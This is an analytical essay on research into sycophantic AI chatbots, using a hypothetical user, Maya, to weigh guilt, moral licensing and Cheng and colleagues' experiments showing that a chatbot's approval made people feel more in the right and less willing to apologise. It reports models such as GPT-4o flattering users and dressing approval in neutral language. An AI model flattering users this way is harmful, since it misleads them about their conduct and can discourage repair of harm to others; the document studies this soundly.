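Psychologists often distinguish guilt about something a person did from shame about what kind of person they are. Maya feels guilt if she thinks "I shouldn't have told Priya" and shame if she thinks "I'm a terrible friend". If a chatbot approves of what she did, it removes the grounds for both feelings. If it only approves of her as a person, it could ease her shame but leave her guilt, and the guilt may lead her to call Tom.

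The most direct evidence that guilt leads to repair comes from experiments that reduced guilt. *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 participants. Focused-breathing meditation reduced people's guilt and made them less willing to make up for harm they had done. Statistical analyses suggested that the drop in guilt explained at least part of this lower willingness, including in an experiment that controlled for other emotions.

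These participants became less willing to make amends after an exercise that did not address whether they had been right. A chatbot might therefore make Maya less inclined to apologise just by calming her, without persuading her that she behaved well. Even soothing replies that never mention blame could have this effect, though a test of sycophancy might reasonably count them as harmless.

These results probably differ from those on self-compassion because the two exercises direct attention differently, even though both ought to make people feel better. Concentrating on one's breathing takes attention away from the offence, while writing about the offence with kindness keeps attention on it. In their last experiment, Hafenbrack and colleagues compared the breathing exercise with loving-kindness meditation, in which people direct warm wishes towards others. The loving-kindness meditation led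 to more reparation, apparently because people thought more about others and felt more love. A comforting chatbot might therefore do less damage if it kept bringing the conversation back to Tom.

Repairing the harm is one way to relieve guilt. Carpenter, Carlisle and Tsang (2014) found that making amends was associated with greater self-forgiveness, both among 269 people who recalled a real offence and among 208 who imagined one. They proposed that this is partly because people who have made amends feel that it is morally acceptable to forgive themselves. Ordinarily, Maya might have to apologise before she felt entitled to stop reproaching herself. A chatbot that tells her to let it go lets her feel entitled to do so without making amends to Tom.

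It is unclear whether any trial of an affirming chatbot has measured guilt or discomfort directly. Cheng and colleagues' main outcomes were how right people thought they were, how willing they were to repair the quarrel, and what they thought of the AI. Approval could affect these outcomes by relieving guilt or by convincing people that they had behaved well.

Asking people to rate their guilt before and after the conversation would help, but a fall in guilt would not show whether the conversation had relieved their discomfort or persuaded them that they did nothing wrong, since persuasion alone would also make them feel less guilty. Clearer evidence of relief would come from people who still rated their act as wrong but felt less guilty about it and no longer meant to apologise, because persuasion about the act could not explain that change.

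## Moral licensing and the sense of having done enough

Maya might admit that she wronged Tom and still not call him, because she thinks she has already been a good enough friend. She sat with him for a whole evening when he lost his job, and she has sent him three messages since. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for this effect, in which evidence of their own goodness makes people feel freer to behave badly later. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, attribute it to a feeling of security. People who are confident that their past behavior shows compassion or generosity worry less that their next act will make them feel or look heartless or selfish.

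A chatbot could give Maya that security by telling her that few people put as much into their friendships as she does. If licensing works as the theory describes, she would then be less inclined to apologise. Schumann's experiments suggest the opposite, since people in them apologised more fully after reflecting on their values.

### Credits and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two explanations of licensing. One is that good deeds earn moral credits, which raise people's opinion of themselves, so they can then do something they know is wrong and still feel decent. The other is that good deeds provide moral credentials, which change how people interpret what they do next.

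Maya might think "I ought to ring Tom, but I've done so much for him this year" if she is relying on credits, or "I'm not a gossip, so that wasn't gossiping" if she is relying on credentials. In a trial, credits could make her less willing to apologise while leaving her rating of her act at 3 out of 7. Credentials would raise the rating, and the result would look the same as if the chatbot had persuaded her to rate the act higher.

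Theorists also expect credentials to apply to fewer situations than credits. Credentials should work only when the later act is ambiguous and belongs to the same area of life as the good record. For example, a record of loyalty may make an indiscretion look like concern, but it can't make shoplifting look innocent. Credits could offset almost any lapse except a blatant wrong in the same area of life, which would make the person look like a hypocrite.

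### Monin and Miller's experiments on hiring

Moral licensing became a popular research topic after *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported three experiments with Princeton students. Cheng and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect a chatbot's approval to cause harm.

In the first experiment, some students judged whether five statements about "most women" were right or wrong, including that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. Students rejected an average of 4.15 of the "most" statements but only 2.49 of the "some" statements, so the "most" group had a better chance to show that they weren't sexist. A third group judged no statements. Everyone then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to negotiate with builders, and rated whether the job better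 suited a man or a woman on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured a man.

Men who judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for those who judged the "some" statements and 4.6 for those who judged none. Women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in all three groups, perhaps because the "most" statements insulted them instead of making them feel virtuous. Another 39 men read the statements but rated only how ambiguous they were, and this did not make them readier to favour a man. Rejecting the statements therefore seems to have mattered more than reading them.

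In the second experiment, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group, and the other four were always white men. Students then judged either the cement job or a job in a police force with racist officers. Those whose strongest applicant had been a woman or a Black man favoured a man for the cement job, or a white person for the police job, slightly more than those whose strongest applicant had been a white man (4.8 against 4.4). Choosing the best-qualified applicant is weak evidence of virtue, but it seemed to serve as a credential, and a chatbot's compliment might do the same.

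The third experiment tested whether people need others to know about their credentials. Some students answered both hiring questions for the same experimenter. Others answered the police question for a second experimenter, who apparently wouldn't see their first answer. On the police question, the two groups averaged 4.9 and 4.8, compared with 4.2 for students who hadn't had the chance to choose a Black applicant. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. But only 30 students took part, about ten in each group.

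### From a good deed to a compliment

Maya's situation differs from the students' in two ways. The students earned their credentials by doing something, and Monin and Miller deliberately set aside cases in which someone else tells people that they are unprejudiced. The students also had their credentials before they faced the second choice. Maya has already told Priya, so praise could only license what she does next, such as letting Tom's silence continue, or change how she looks back on what she did.

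The closest thing to praise in licensing research is probably an exercise in which people describe themselves in writing with flattering words such as "fair" and "generous". Ferguson and colleagues recount that one team found people gave less to charity afterwards, another found they behaved more generously, and a replication found no effect. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 22 results from writing exercises about morality, with 4,334 participants. The average effect was 0.01 in Hedges' g (almost the same as Cohen's d), compared with 0.26 in experiments where people actually did something good. Describing oneself favourably in writing seems to produce very little licensing, and a chatbot's compliment may produce no more.

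The wording of the praise might matter. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of earlier research, people are more likely to keep behaving well when they think abstractly about how a good deed connects with their values, and more likely to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have done. A chatbot that told Maya "loyalty obviously matters to you" might therefore encourage her to call Tom, while "you've already messaged him three times" might make her feel free to stop. This is a reasonable guess, but Ferguson and colleagues compared several theories with 217 results and concluded that no theory readily explained when people license themselves and when they stay consistent.

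### How the average effect shrank

In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing and estimated an average effect size of d = 0.31. An average like this is too high if there is publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results than other results.

Suppose the true effect is d = 0.1 and many teams test it with 40 people in each of two groups. A study of this size reaches significance only if the observed d is about 0.44 or more. About one study in 15 will reach significance in the expected direction, and the effects in those studies will average about 0.54. If journals publish only those, readers will think the effect is more than five times its true size. With 400 people in each group, a d of only about 0.14 is significant, and the significant results will average about 0.18. Publication bias therefore tends to produce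 a literature in which small studies report larger effects than big ones.

Researchers can use that pattern to correct the average. In its simplest form, a method called PET-PEESE draws a line through the results of smaller and larger studies and extends it to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part. In the example above, the line would end at about 0.02, which is much closer to the truth than 0.54 but too low. A selection model instead estimates how often non-significant results go unpublished and adjusts the average for the missing ones.

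*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) applied both methods to a larger collection of studies that Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch assembled in 2017. Kuper and Bott first corrected some errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that the earlier analysis had recorded as more than 3. The remaining 76 results averaged 0.27. PET-PEESE reduced this to −0.05 (confidence interval −0.26 to 0.16), and the selection model reduced it to 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29). A true effect between 0.06 and 0.16 would fit both intervals. Kuper and Bott suspect that even 0.18 is too high, partly because researchers sometimes count a result just short of significance as support for licensing. When they allowed for this in an exploratory analysis, the selection model's estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower.

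Large replications are better evidence because they don't depend on guesses about missing studies. Kuper and Bott list two sets of experiments, with 801 and 1,274 participants, that found no licensing. Many Labs 3, a multi-laboratory project, ran a version of Monin and Miller's study with 3,134 people and did find licensing, but the effect was much smaller than in the original (d = 0.15, compared with 0.87).

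In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans. The licensing effect was close to zero for ethnicity. For gender it was reversed (d between −0.38 and −0.50), so people who had been given the chance to hire a strong female candidate were less inclined to favour a man afterwards.

To avoid picking the weakest studies, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew experiments at random from the literature and reran them online with 2.5 times as many people. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing. In the new data, only two did, one of them just short of significance, while five showed the opposite and 18 showed no clear effect. The typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one its replication found.

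Ferguson and colleagues found that after doing something good, people were somewhat more likely to do something bad, such as cheating (g = 0.25), but not reliably less likely to do something else good. Apologizing is a good act, so this result makes it less likely that licensing would stop Maya from doing it.

### Does a chatbot count as an audience?

Rotella and colleagues offer another explanation for the failed replications. They argue that licensing depends on reputation, because someone who has made a good impression can behave slightly less well and still keep it. If so, the effect should disappear in online experiments, where nobody is watching. They analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the results, where they could, by how closely others had observed the participants.

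| Who was watching | Results | People | Average effect (g) | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were present but not observing directly | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Participants answered to someone or got feedback | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The difference is striking, but the bottom row rests on 546 people, and the plausible range for its corrected effect runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The experiments were not randomly assigned to be observed or unobserved, so they may differ in other ways. The pattern also conflicts with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which credentials seemed to work even in front of someone who didn't know about them, though ten people per group is too few to be conclusive.

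Maya can tell a chatbot what she did and get feedback, as she could with a human observer. But its praise can't do much for her reputation, because it has no contact with Tom or the people at the next party. It also has no information about what she does after the conversation unless she tells it. Rotella and colleagues advise experimenters to keep the same observer throughout, since people may need to establish themselves again with a new one. Tom and Priya haven't heard the chatbot's praise, so on this account it shouldn't make Maya feel any freer in how she treats them. Praise from a friend who sees her every week would be more likely to have that effect.

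Licensing might still occur if Maya felt that the chatbot was judging her, or if she showed its praise to other people. Whether users feel watched in this way is an open question. But if licensing does require a human audience, the failed online replications are more relevant to chatbots than to life in general. They may not capture an effect that occurs face to face, but people usually consult chatbots alone at a screen, where the corrected estimate is about zero.

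### Praise for one thing, conduct in another

Licensing and persuasion could both make Maya less willing to apologise to Tom, but only licensing predicts an effect on unrelated conduct. If the chatbot persuades her that telling Priya was acceptable, she has no reason to give less to a food bank the next day. If its praise has given her moral credits, she might give less, even though she and the chatbot never discussed charity.

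A test of moral licensing has to measure conduct unrelated to what the person discussed with the chatbot. If Maya became careless with another friend's secret, moral credentials could be the reason, but she might also have accepted the chatbot's argument that worried friends may share private news.

A trial could have people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that praises them as a person, one that tells them only that their act was acceptable, or a neutral one. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they would get a small bonus, some of which they could donate. They would also do a task in which they could overstate their score for extra money, since licensing seems more reliable when the later act is bad. If praise licenses people, those who received it should donate less or cheat more, even if they judge their part in the quarrel no more favourably. If the chatbot only persuades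 them, their view of the quarrel should change but their donations and reported scores should not. Praised participants might instead donate more, which would suggest that being called a good person encourages people to act like one.

Such a trial would need about 480 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.18, the higher of Kuper and Bott's two main estimates. For a d of 0.1, it would need about 1,570 in each group.

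No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured people's generosity or honesty in an unrelated matter after an AI praised them. The idea that chatbots license bad behaviour is therefore an inference from research on people's own good deeds, which has replicated poorly. Moral credits are also supposed to work by raising people's opinion of themselves, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such rise over three weeks with an affirming chatbot. When a trial finds that a chatbot's approval makes people less willing to apologise for the act they discussed, persuasion or relief from guilt is a likelier explanation than licensing.

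## The Stanford experiments on quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, tested directly whether approval makes people think better of their part in a quarrel and makes them less willing to repair the harm. Their article, published in Science in March 2026, reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. The experiments are numbered 2a, 2b and 3 because study 1 was a survey of how often 11 language models approve of what users do. In 2a and 2b, people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In study 3, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot.

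### Four disputes from an internet forum

The imagined disputes came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose four posts in which the top comment blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. One poster announced a pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, and the news reached a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. A 15-year-old said in front of her mother's family that her aunt was the one who raised her. Another poster berated her sister for asking a 16-year-old to cook dinner. The fourth had married into a very rich family and gave a cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse, and the girl's mother was livid at being outspent.

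The approving replies were GPT-4o's original answers. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to blame the poster, using the arguments from the forum. In the pregnancy case, the approving reply said the poster had acted "as cautiously as possible, given the context", while the rewritten one called their actions "poorly thought out". Participants didn't know what the forum had decided.

Study 2a had 804 participants and also varied the tone, so each reply came in a plain version and a warm, chatty one. Study 2b had 801 participants and used only the plain versions. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system, though a language model had written every reply.

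After reading the reply, participants wrote their reaction and then a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated how right or wrong their behaviour was, from 1 to 7. They also rated their agreement with three statements about repair, each beginning "I should". The combined score therefore reflects obligation as much as intention, since a participant could agree completely that they should apologise and still not plan to do so.

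### Eight turns about a real quarrel

For study 3, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and asked whether they had been through something "very similar" to any of four situations. In these, someone upset a partner by going to an ex's art show, told a friend's crush about the friend's feelings, left a sibling off a party list, or talked about a new relationship to a friend who was going through a breakup. The researchers turned away the 881 people who had not, and 800 remained after an attention check. Maya would probably have qualified because, like the person who spoke to the crush, she passed on something private while trying to help a friend.

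Participants described their quarrel to a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. They could argue with it and ask it to judge what they had done. Hidden instructions told the affirming chatbot to respond as someone who saw the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The instructions told the comparison chatbot to treat those actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" and the user as being in the wrong.

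Both chatbots had to be polite, respectful and empathic, and neither could suggest an action unless the user asked about one, for example by typing "Should I apologize?". This restriction was sensible because, without it, the challenging chatbot could have urged everyone to apologize, and a difference in repair might have reflected that advice rather than its assessment of their conduct.

### How much the ratings changed

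The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | People | Rated themselves more right by | Were less willing to repair by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (imagined dispute) | 804 | 2.07 points (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.34 points (1.03 to 1.65) |
| 2b (imagined dispute) | 801 | 1.55 points (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.04 points (0.71 to 1.36) |
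| 3 (real quarrel) | 800 | 1.03 points (0.81 to 1.26) | 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75) |

All six differences remained significant after Cheng and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes. The figures for 2a apply to the plain replies, and the differences averaged over both tones were 2.04 and 1.45.

The effects were smallest in study 3, where people discussed their own quarrels. A plausible reason is that they remembered what the other person had said and how that person had looked, whereas people imagining a dispute had only a paragraph to go on, so one confident reply could decide their view of it. The comparison can't confirm this, because study 3 also used different quarrels and a conversation instead of a single reply.

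People's willingness to repair changed less than their judgments of how right they were. For each one-point rise in those judgments, willingness fell by about two thirds of a point in the imagined disputes and about half a point in the real quarrels. People deciding whether to apologise to a real friend or sibling presumably consider more than who was right.

Willingness to repair harm also depended on what people had done. In study 3, those who had excluded someone were 0.67 points more willing than those who had involved themselves in someone else's business, a larger gap than the 0.49 points between the two chatbots.

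### Percentages and Cohen's d

Cheng and colleagues also express these differences as percentages. Approval raised participants' sense of being right by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments and lowered their willingness to repair by 28%, 21% and 10%. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeated these figures. Readers could easily mistake the 25%, for example, for the share of participants who changed their minds.

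The percentages also depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. In the live chat, average rightness was about 4.1 with the challenging chatbot and 5.1 with the affirming one, an increase of about 25%. If the same answers had been numbered from 0 to 6, the averages would have been 3.1 and 4.1, an increase of about a third. On a scale from −3 to +3, they would have been 0.1 and 1.1, roughly a tenfold increase.

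Cohen's d doesn't have this problem, because renumbering the options leaves both the gap and the spread of the ratings unchanged. The spread can be estimated from the standard error, which measures how much the gap between the groups would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment. With two groups of equal size, the standard error is about twice the standard deviation divided by the square root of N, the total number of people. Turning this around gives:

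standard deviation ≈ standard error × √N / 2

In the live chat, the standard error for willingness to repair was about 0.133, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.88 points (0.133 × √800 / 2). Dividing the gap of 0.49 by 1.88 gives a d of about 0.26. For rightness, the standard error of 0.116 gives a standard deviation of 1.64, so the gap of 1.03 gives a d of about 0.63.

By the usual convention, approval had a medium effect on how right people thought they were and a small effect on their willingness to repair. Dividing the ends of the confidence intervals by the same standard deviations gives plausible ranges of about 0.49 to 0.77 for rightness and 0.12 to 0.40 for repair. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the affirming chatbot would rate themselves as more right about 67% of the time, and the person with the challenging chatbot would be more willing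 to repair about 57% of the time. If approval had no effect, both figures would be about 50%.

The effects in the imagined disputes were much larger. The same method gives a d for rightness of about 1.3 in 2a and 0.9 in 2b, and a d for repair of about 0.8 and 0.6. (Each estimate compares only half the participants, so N is about 400.) The live chat, where the effect on repair was less than half as large, is a better starting point for estimating what approval might do to Maya.

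### The letters

Cheng and colleagues also counted how many people apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person. They found that 75% of those who had received disapproval did so, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't set out to test a prediction.

Fortune (2026) appears to be mistaken in describing the letters as coming from the 800 people who discussed real conflicts, which would make them much stronger evidence. The Science article describes people writing messages only in the experiments with imagined disputes, and its preprint lists the message request under the design of those experiments. After the live chat, people wrote only about their impression of the AI. The letters were therefore addressed to characters in somebody else's story, such as the sister-in-law at Christmas.

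The letters are also limited as evidence because the request asked people to write at least two sentences "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong". Participants who had accepted the verdict in the reply would naturally repeat it, so the letters measure much the same thing as the ratings of rightness. They don't show how many people would have apologised without being asked to write.

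The difference between 75% and 50% is also no larger than we would expect from the ratings. The odds of apologising or admitting fault are 3 to 1 at 75% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so they differ by a factor of three. A standard conversion multiplies the natural logarithm of 3 by 0.55, which gives a d of about 0.6, close to the effects on willingness to repair in the same experiments.

Half of the people who had just read that they were not in the wrong still apologised or admitted fault. Some may have disagreed with the reply, and others may have thought an apology was the decent thing to offer anyway, especially when it took only a sentence.

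Writing the letter before giving the ratings might also have affected them, much as arguing one partner's case swayed McGregor and Holmes's students. People who read that they were right and then have to explain why may become more convinced of it, and the same may happen to people who have to explain why they were wrong. People in the live chat did not write such a letter, which could be one reason the effects there were smaller.

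### Tone, labels and attitudes to AI

In 2a, whether the chatbot's tone was warm or plain made no significant difference to either outcome. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect its users, but the results only partly support this. The best estimate was that a warm tone increased approval's effect on repair by 0.21 points, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 0.22 to an increase of 0.65. The effect with the plain tone was 1.34 points, so warmth could have increased it by up to about half without the experiment reliably detecting the change.

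In 2b, people trusted a supposed human more than a supposed AI, but their belief about who wrote the reply made no significant difference to how much it influenced them. A notice that says "this answer was written by AI" would therefore probably do little for Maya, who already knows that.

In experiment 2b, approval made participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair, and both effects were larger among those who saw the source as more objective. But Cheng and colleagues didn't randomly assign how objective the source seemed. People are likely to call a source objective when they find its reply convincing, so being persuaded could have raised the objectivity ratings rather than the reverse.

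The influence of people's general attitudes to AI was less consistent. In study 2a, the AI's approval did more to convince people they were right if they thought well of AI, but this difference wasn't significant in the live chat. Cheng and colleagues infer from this, and from the lack of other differences between groups, that almost anyone can be susceptible. They may be right, but experiments of this size can easily miss differences in susceptibility, and an average effect doesn't show that everyone was affected.

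The preprint provides tentative evidence that some people may be more susceptible than others. In both 2a and the live chat, approval reduced willingness to repair more among people with favourable attitudes to AI, by 0.21 and 0.20 points for each additional point on the attitude scale. Neither result remained significant after Cheng and colleagues corrected for the many traits they tested. The live chat result would have been significant (p = 0.015) if the idea had come from 2a and the live chat had tested only that idea. But participants answered the questions about AI after receiving the reply, so it might have influenced their attitudes.

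### A verdict from a fair observer

These results are consistent with people treating the AI's verdict as information, without deceiving themselves. Maya isn't sure whether she did wrong, so she asks a source she believes is impartial. If it tells her she was right, she has a reason to think so, just as she would if a sensible stranger had said it.

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the right. She assumes that chatbots approve of 80% of users who were in the right and 30% of those who were in the wrong. If the chatbot approves of her, she should raise her estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If it disapproves, she should lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. Two people with identical quarrels could therefore end up 51 percentage points apart, even if neither wanted to feel innocent.

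They would be reasoning soundly from a false assumption about the chatbot. In the live chat, one chatbot approved of everyone and the other disapproved of everyone, so neither verdict was evidence of who was right. A participant who knew this should have stayed at 50%, unless the chatbot also offered a good argument.

The information explanation accounts for why approval had the largest effects in the imagined disputes, where people had little other evidence. Dissonance and guilt theories explain this less well. Participants in 2a and 2b only imagined announcing a pregnancy or insulting their mother, so they had little guilt to relieve. People can take an imagined role personally, as Stillwell and Baumeister's participants did when they left out facts that made their character look bad. But if relief from guilt were the main cause, we would expect the largest effects among people who had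 actually hurt someone.

Cheng and colleagues accept part of this explanation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter in Science in July 2026, they note that people often see AI systems as external, neutral and objective sources. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, a blog post by Simanaitis (2026) that quotes the exchange, they also agreed that it was important to separate the effects of emotional validation and perceived authority. They think perceived objectivity makes sycophancy more harmful. This is compatible with the information explanation, since a biased adviser does the most damage when people believe it is fair.

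Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants described both kinds of AI as objective at the same rate, and interprets this as a sign that users couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. In the preprint, the rates were 7% of written reactions to the affirming AI and 8% of those to the comparison AI. Most people didn't mention objectivity, so this is weak evidence of what they noticed. In the live chat, the comparison chatbot was just as biased as the affirming one, so people had no reason to find it more objective. Still, the similar rates suggest that some people took whichever verdict they received as impartial.

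Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says in Stanford's account that users know these systems flatter them. This counts against the information explanation, because users who know this should already discount a chatbot's approval. They may know it in general, though, and forget it when a particular reply sounds reasonable. According to the same account, models rarely tell users outright that they are "right" and tend to put their approval in neutral, academic language. When a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, one model's reply sounded more like analysis than a compliment. It called the behavior "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

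To test whether people use the chatbot's verdict as information, researchers could tell a random half of the participants beforehand that the chatbot will take their side whatever they say. If people do use the verdict this way, approval should affect this half much less. If these participants still rate themselves as more right and apologise less, the approval must work in some other way, perhaps by making them feel better or by giving them arguments they find convincing on their own merits.

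### What the affirming chatbot left out

The two chatbots in the live chat differed in their verdicts and in how often they raised the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the affirming chatbot's messages raised it, and that the challenging chatbot did so much more often. GPT-4o labeled the messages, and two experts who checked a sample of 100 agreed with its labels on point of view 85% and 94% of the time.

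The instructions didn't mention the other person's feelings, but a chatbot explaining why Maya was wrong will almost inevitably bring up Tom, while one explaining why she was right can discuss only her worries and good intentions. The challenging chatbot may therefore have made people more willing to apologise mainly by reminding them of someone they had hurt, rather than by telling them they were wrong.

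This matters for the design of chatbots, because a chatbot can approve of what a user did and still discuss the other person's perspective. It could tell Maya that confiding in Priya was understandable and also describe how Tom must have felt when he got Priya's text. To separate the two influences, an experiment would need four chatbots, two approving and two disapproving, with one of each pair presenting the other person's perspective.

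### Approval, criticism or both

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophantic AI "reduced participants' willingness" to repair conflicts. The experiments show that people who received approval were less willing than people who received disapproval, but some of that gap could exist because disapproval increased willingness rather than because approval reduced it.

The live chat experiment can't show how much the agreeable chatbot raised people's ratings of their own conduct and how much the challenging one lowered them, because people gave ratings only after the conversation. People tend to describe their own offences favourably, so without any chatbot they would probably have rated themselves above the challenging group's average of 4.1. If so, criticism explains at least part of the difference between the groups. In experiments on political attitudes described by PsyPost, agreeable chatbots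 made people more certain of their views and disagreeable ones made them less certain, so both effects are plausible here.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval, but that doesn't explain why they also left out a group that used no chatbot.

The comparison also affects whether the results count as harm. The imagined disputes at least had an outside standard, because the forum had blamed the poster. People moved away from that judgment when the AI approved of their conduct and towards it when the AI disapproved. The forum's verdict is an imperfect standard, because the researchers deliberately picked posts on which the forum and GPT-4o disagreed, but it gives some reason to call the approval unwarranted.

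The real quarrels had no such standard. Cheng and colleagues looked for cases where reasonable people could take either side, then had one chatbot treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. For someone who didn't invite a brother to a small party, that verdict is probably further from the truth than approval would be. The people who spoke to the challenging chatbot may have been too hard on themselves, and some of their extra willingness to apologise may have been misplaced. The live chat is good evidence that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but it can't show which group judged itself more accurately.

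In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal link. But Meng questions the survey's comparison of 11 models with human answers, such as highly rated comments from strangers online, because people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied that strangers with no stake in a quarrel are a reasonable standard, and that how people closer to the user would compare is an open question. Most people can also take a quarrel to someone other than a chatbot, but the experiments don't show how a friend's response would compare, because no participant heard from one.

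### Which quarrels, which people and when

The researchers kept the real quarrels fairly minor to avoid distressing anyone, and chose ambiguous ones partly because people's views of them would be easier to change. We can't tell from these experiments whether the effects would be smaller or larger when someone has plainly done wrong, such as by stealing from a friend. They might be smaller, because few people would believe a chatbot that excused the theft. Or approval might do more damage, because more depends on whether the person makes amends.

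Participants also recalled these quarrels for a survey. Some may have apologised long ago, which would make "I should apologize for what happened" an odd statement to rate. Maya asks on the evening that Tom stops answering, when she is upset and hasn't decided what to do. She might be easier to sway than someone looking back on a settled argument, or she might be so worried about losing Tom that no reassurance would keep her from calling.

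All the participants lived in the United States and were fluent in English, and their average age was 38. Cheng and colleagues caution that the results may reflect American norms. Mezulis and colleagues found that the tendency to explain one's own conduct favourably varies between countries, so an AI's approval might have a different effect where people blame themselves more readily.

All participants answered within minutes of reading the reply or finishing the chat. At the end of the live chat study, the researchers told participants which chatbot they had been given and explained that its opinion was not a real judgment of them. This was the right way to treat people who had just been told that their behaviour was morally unacceptable, but it also means that a follow-up a week later would not have shown how long the effect of an uncorrected verdict lasts.

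## Trials against a neutral chatbot or no chatbot

The Stanford experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how Maya would have judged herself if the chatbot had taken no side or if she had never used it. Other trials have used a neutral chatbot or no chatbot as the comparison.

An affirming chatbot and a neutral one differ mainly in how much they approve of what the user did, so comparing the people who use them shows the effect of approval. Comparing people who use an ordinary chatbot, which has no instructions to agree or disagree, with people who use no chatbot shows the overall effect of using AI on their judgment. The ordinary chatbot may approve of what Maya did, but it also gives her facts and arguments, and she has to put the story into words to use it. If approval does some harm but these other effects do more good, people would be better off with the chatbot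 than without it, and better off still with a less agreeable one.

### Taking the approval out of a reply

A neutral chatbot is harder to build than an affirming one because language models tend to approve of users even when nobody tells them to. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write a reply without instructions about whose side to take, then used a second call to a language model to remove any words that validated or affirmed the user. For Maya, a first draft might say that anyone would have turned to a mutual friend, that Tom may need time, and that she could write to him. The second call would delete only the remark about what anyone would have done. The affirming chatbot used the same model and the same instructions about tone and format, but was also told to agree with users and support their views.

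In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the affirming chatbot or the neutral one. They rated the affirming chatbot much higher for validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07, not significant). Some may still have read approval into the neutral replies, as the Stanford researchers feared, but participants clearly found less approval in them than in the affirming replies.

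### Blame after one conversation

In a three-week trial, people who used an affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their dealings with others than people who used a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one possible reason, that the chatbot had turned users against the people they had quarrelled with, in a separate preregistered study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who used the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who used the neutral one did, and they were no less inclined to take that person's perspective.

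The article reports this in a footnote without effect sizes or confidence intervals, so the best way to judge what the study could have missed is by its number of participants. If it had two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.17. With a third group, the effect would have had to be about d = 0.21 for the same chance of detection. A medium effect of approval on blame is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

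This seems to conflict with the live chat at Stanford, where the two groups differed by about 0.63 standard deviations in how right they thought they were and 0.26 in their willingness to repair the harm. But those differences included the effect of criticism as well as approval. If approval changes blame of the other person as much as it changes people's sense of being right, and it produced half of the 0.63 difference, its effect on blame would be about 0.31. A study with two groups of this size would almost certainly have detected that. If approval produced only a quarter of the difference, the effect would be about 0.16, and the study would have missed it about one time in four.

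So approval may have contributed only a small part of the Stanford gap. Approval may also make people feel more in the right without making them blame anyone else. Maya could accept that telling Priya was fine and still think Tom has good reason to be upset. That is easier in a quarrel like hers, where one person acted and the other was hurt, than in one where both traded insults. She could also decide not to apologise because she no longer thinks she has anything to apologise for, even if she doesn't blame Tom. The null result on blame therefore doesn't rule out an effect on people's willingness to repair harm.

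The perspective-taking result is harder to reconcile with one explanation of the Stanford findings, which is that the affirming chatbot reduced apologies because it rarely mentioned the other person. The neutral chatbot was supposed to present several perspectives, but it didn't make people noticeably more willing to consider the other person's. Perhaps a general reminder that there are two sides has less effect than a specific description of how a friend must have felt.

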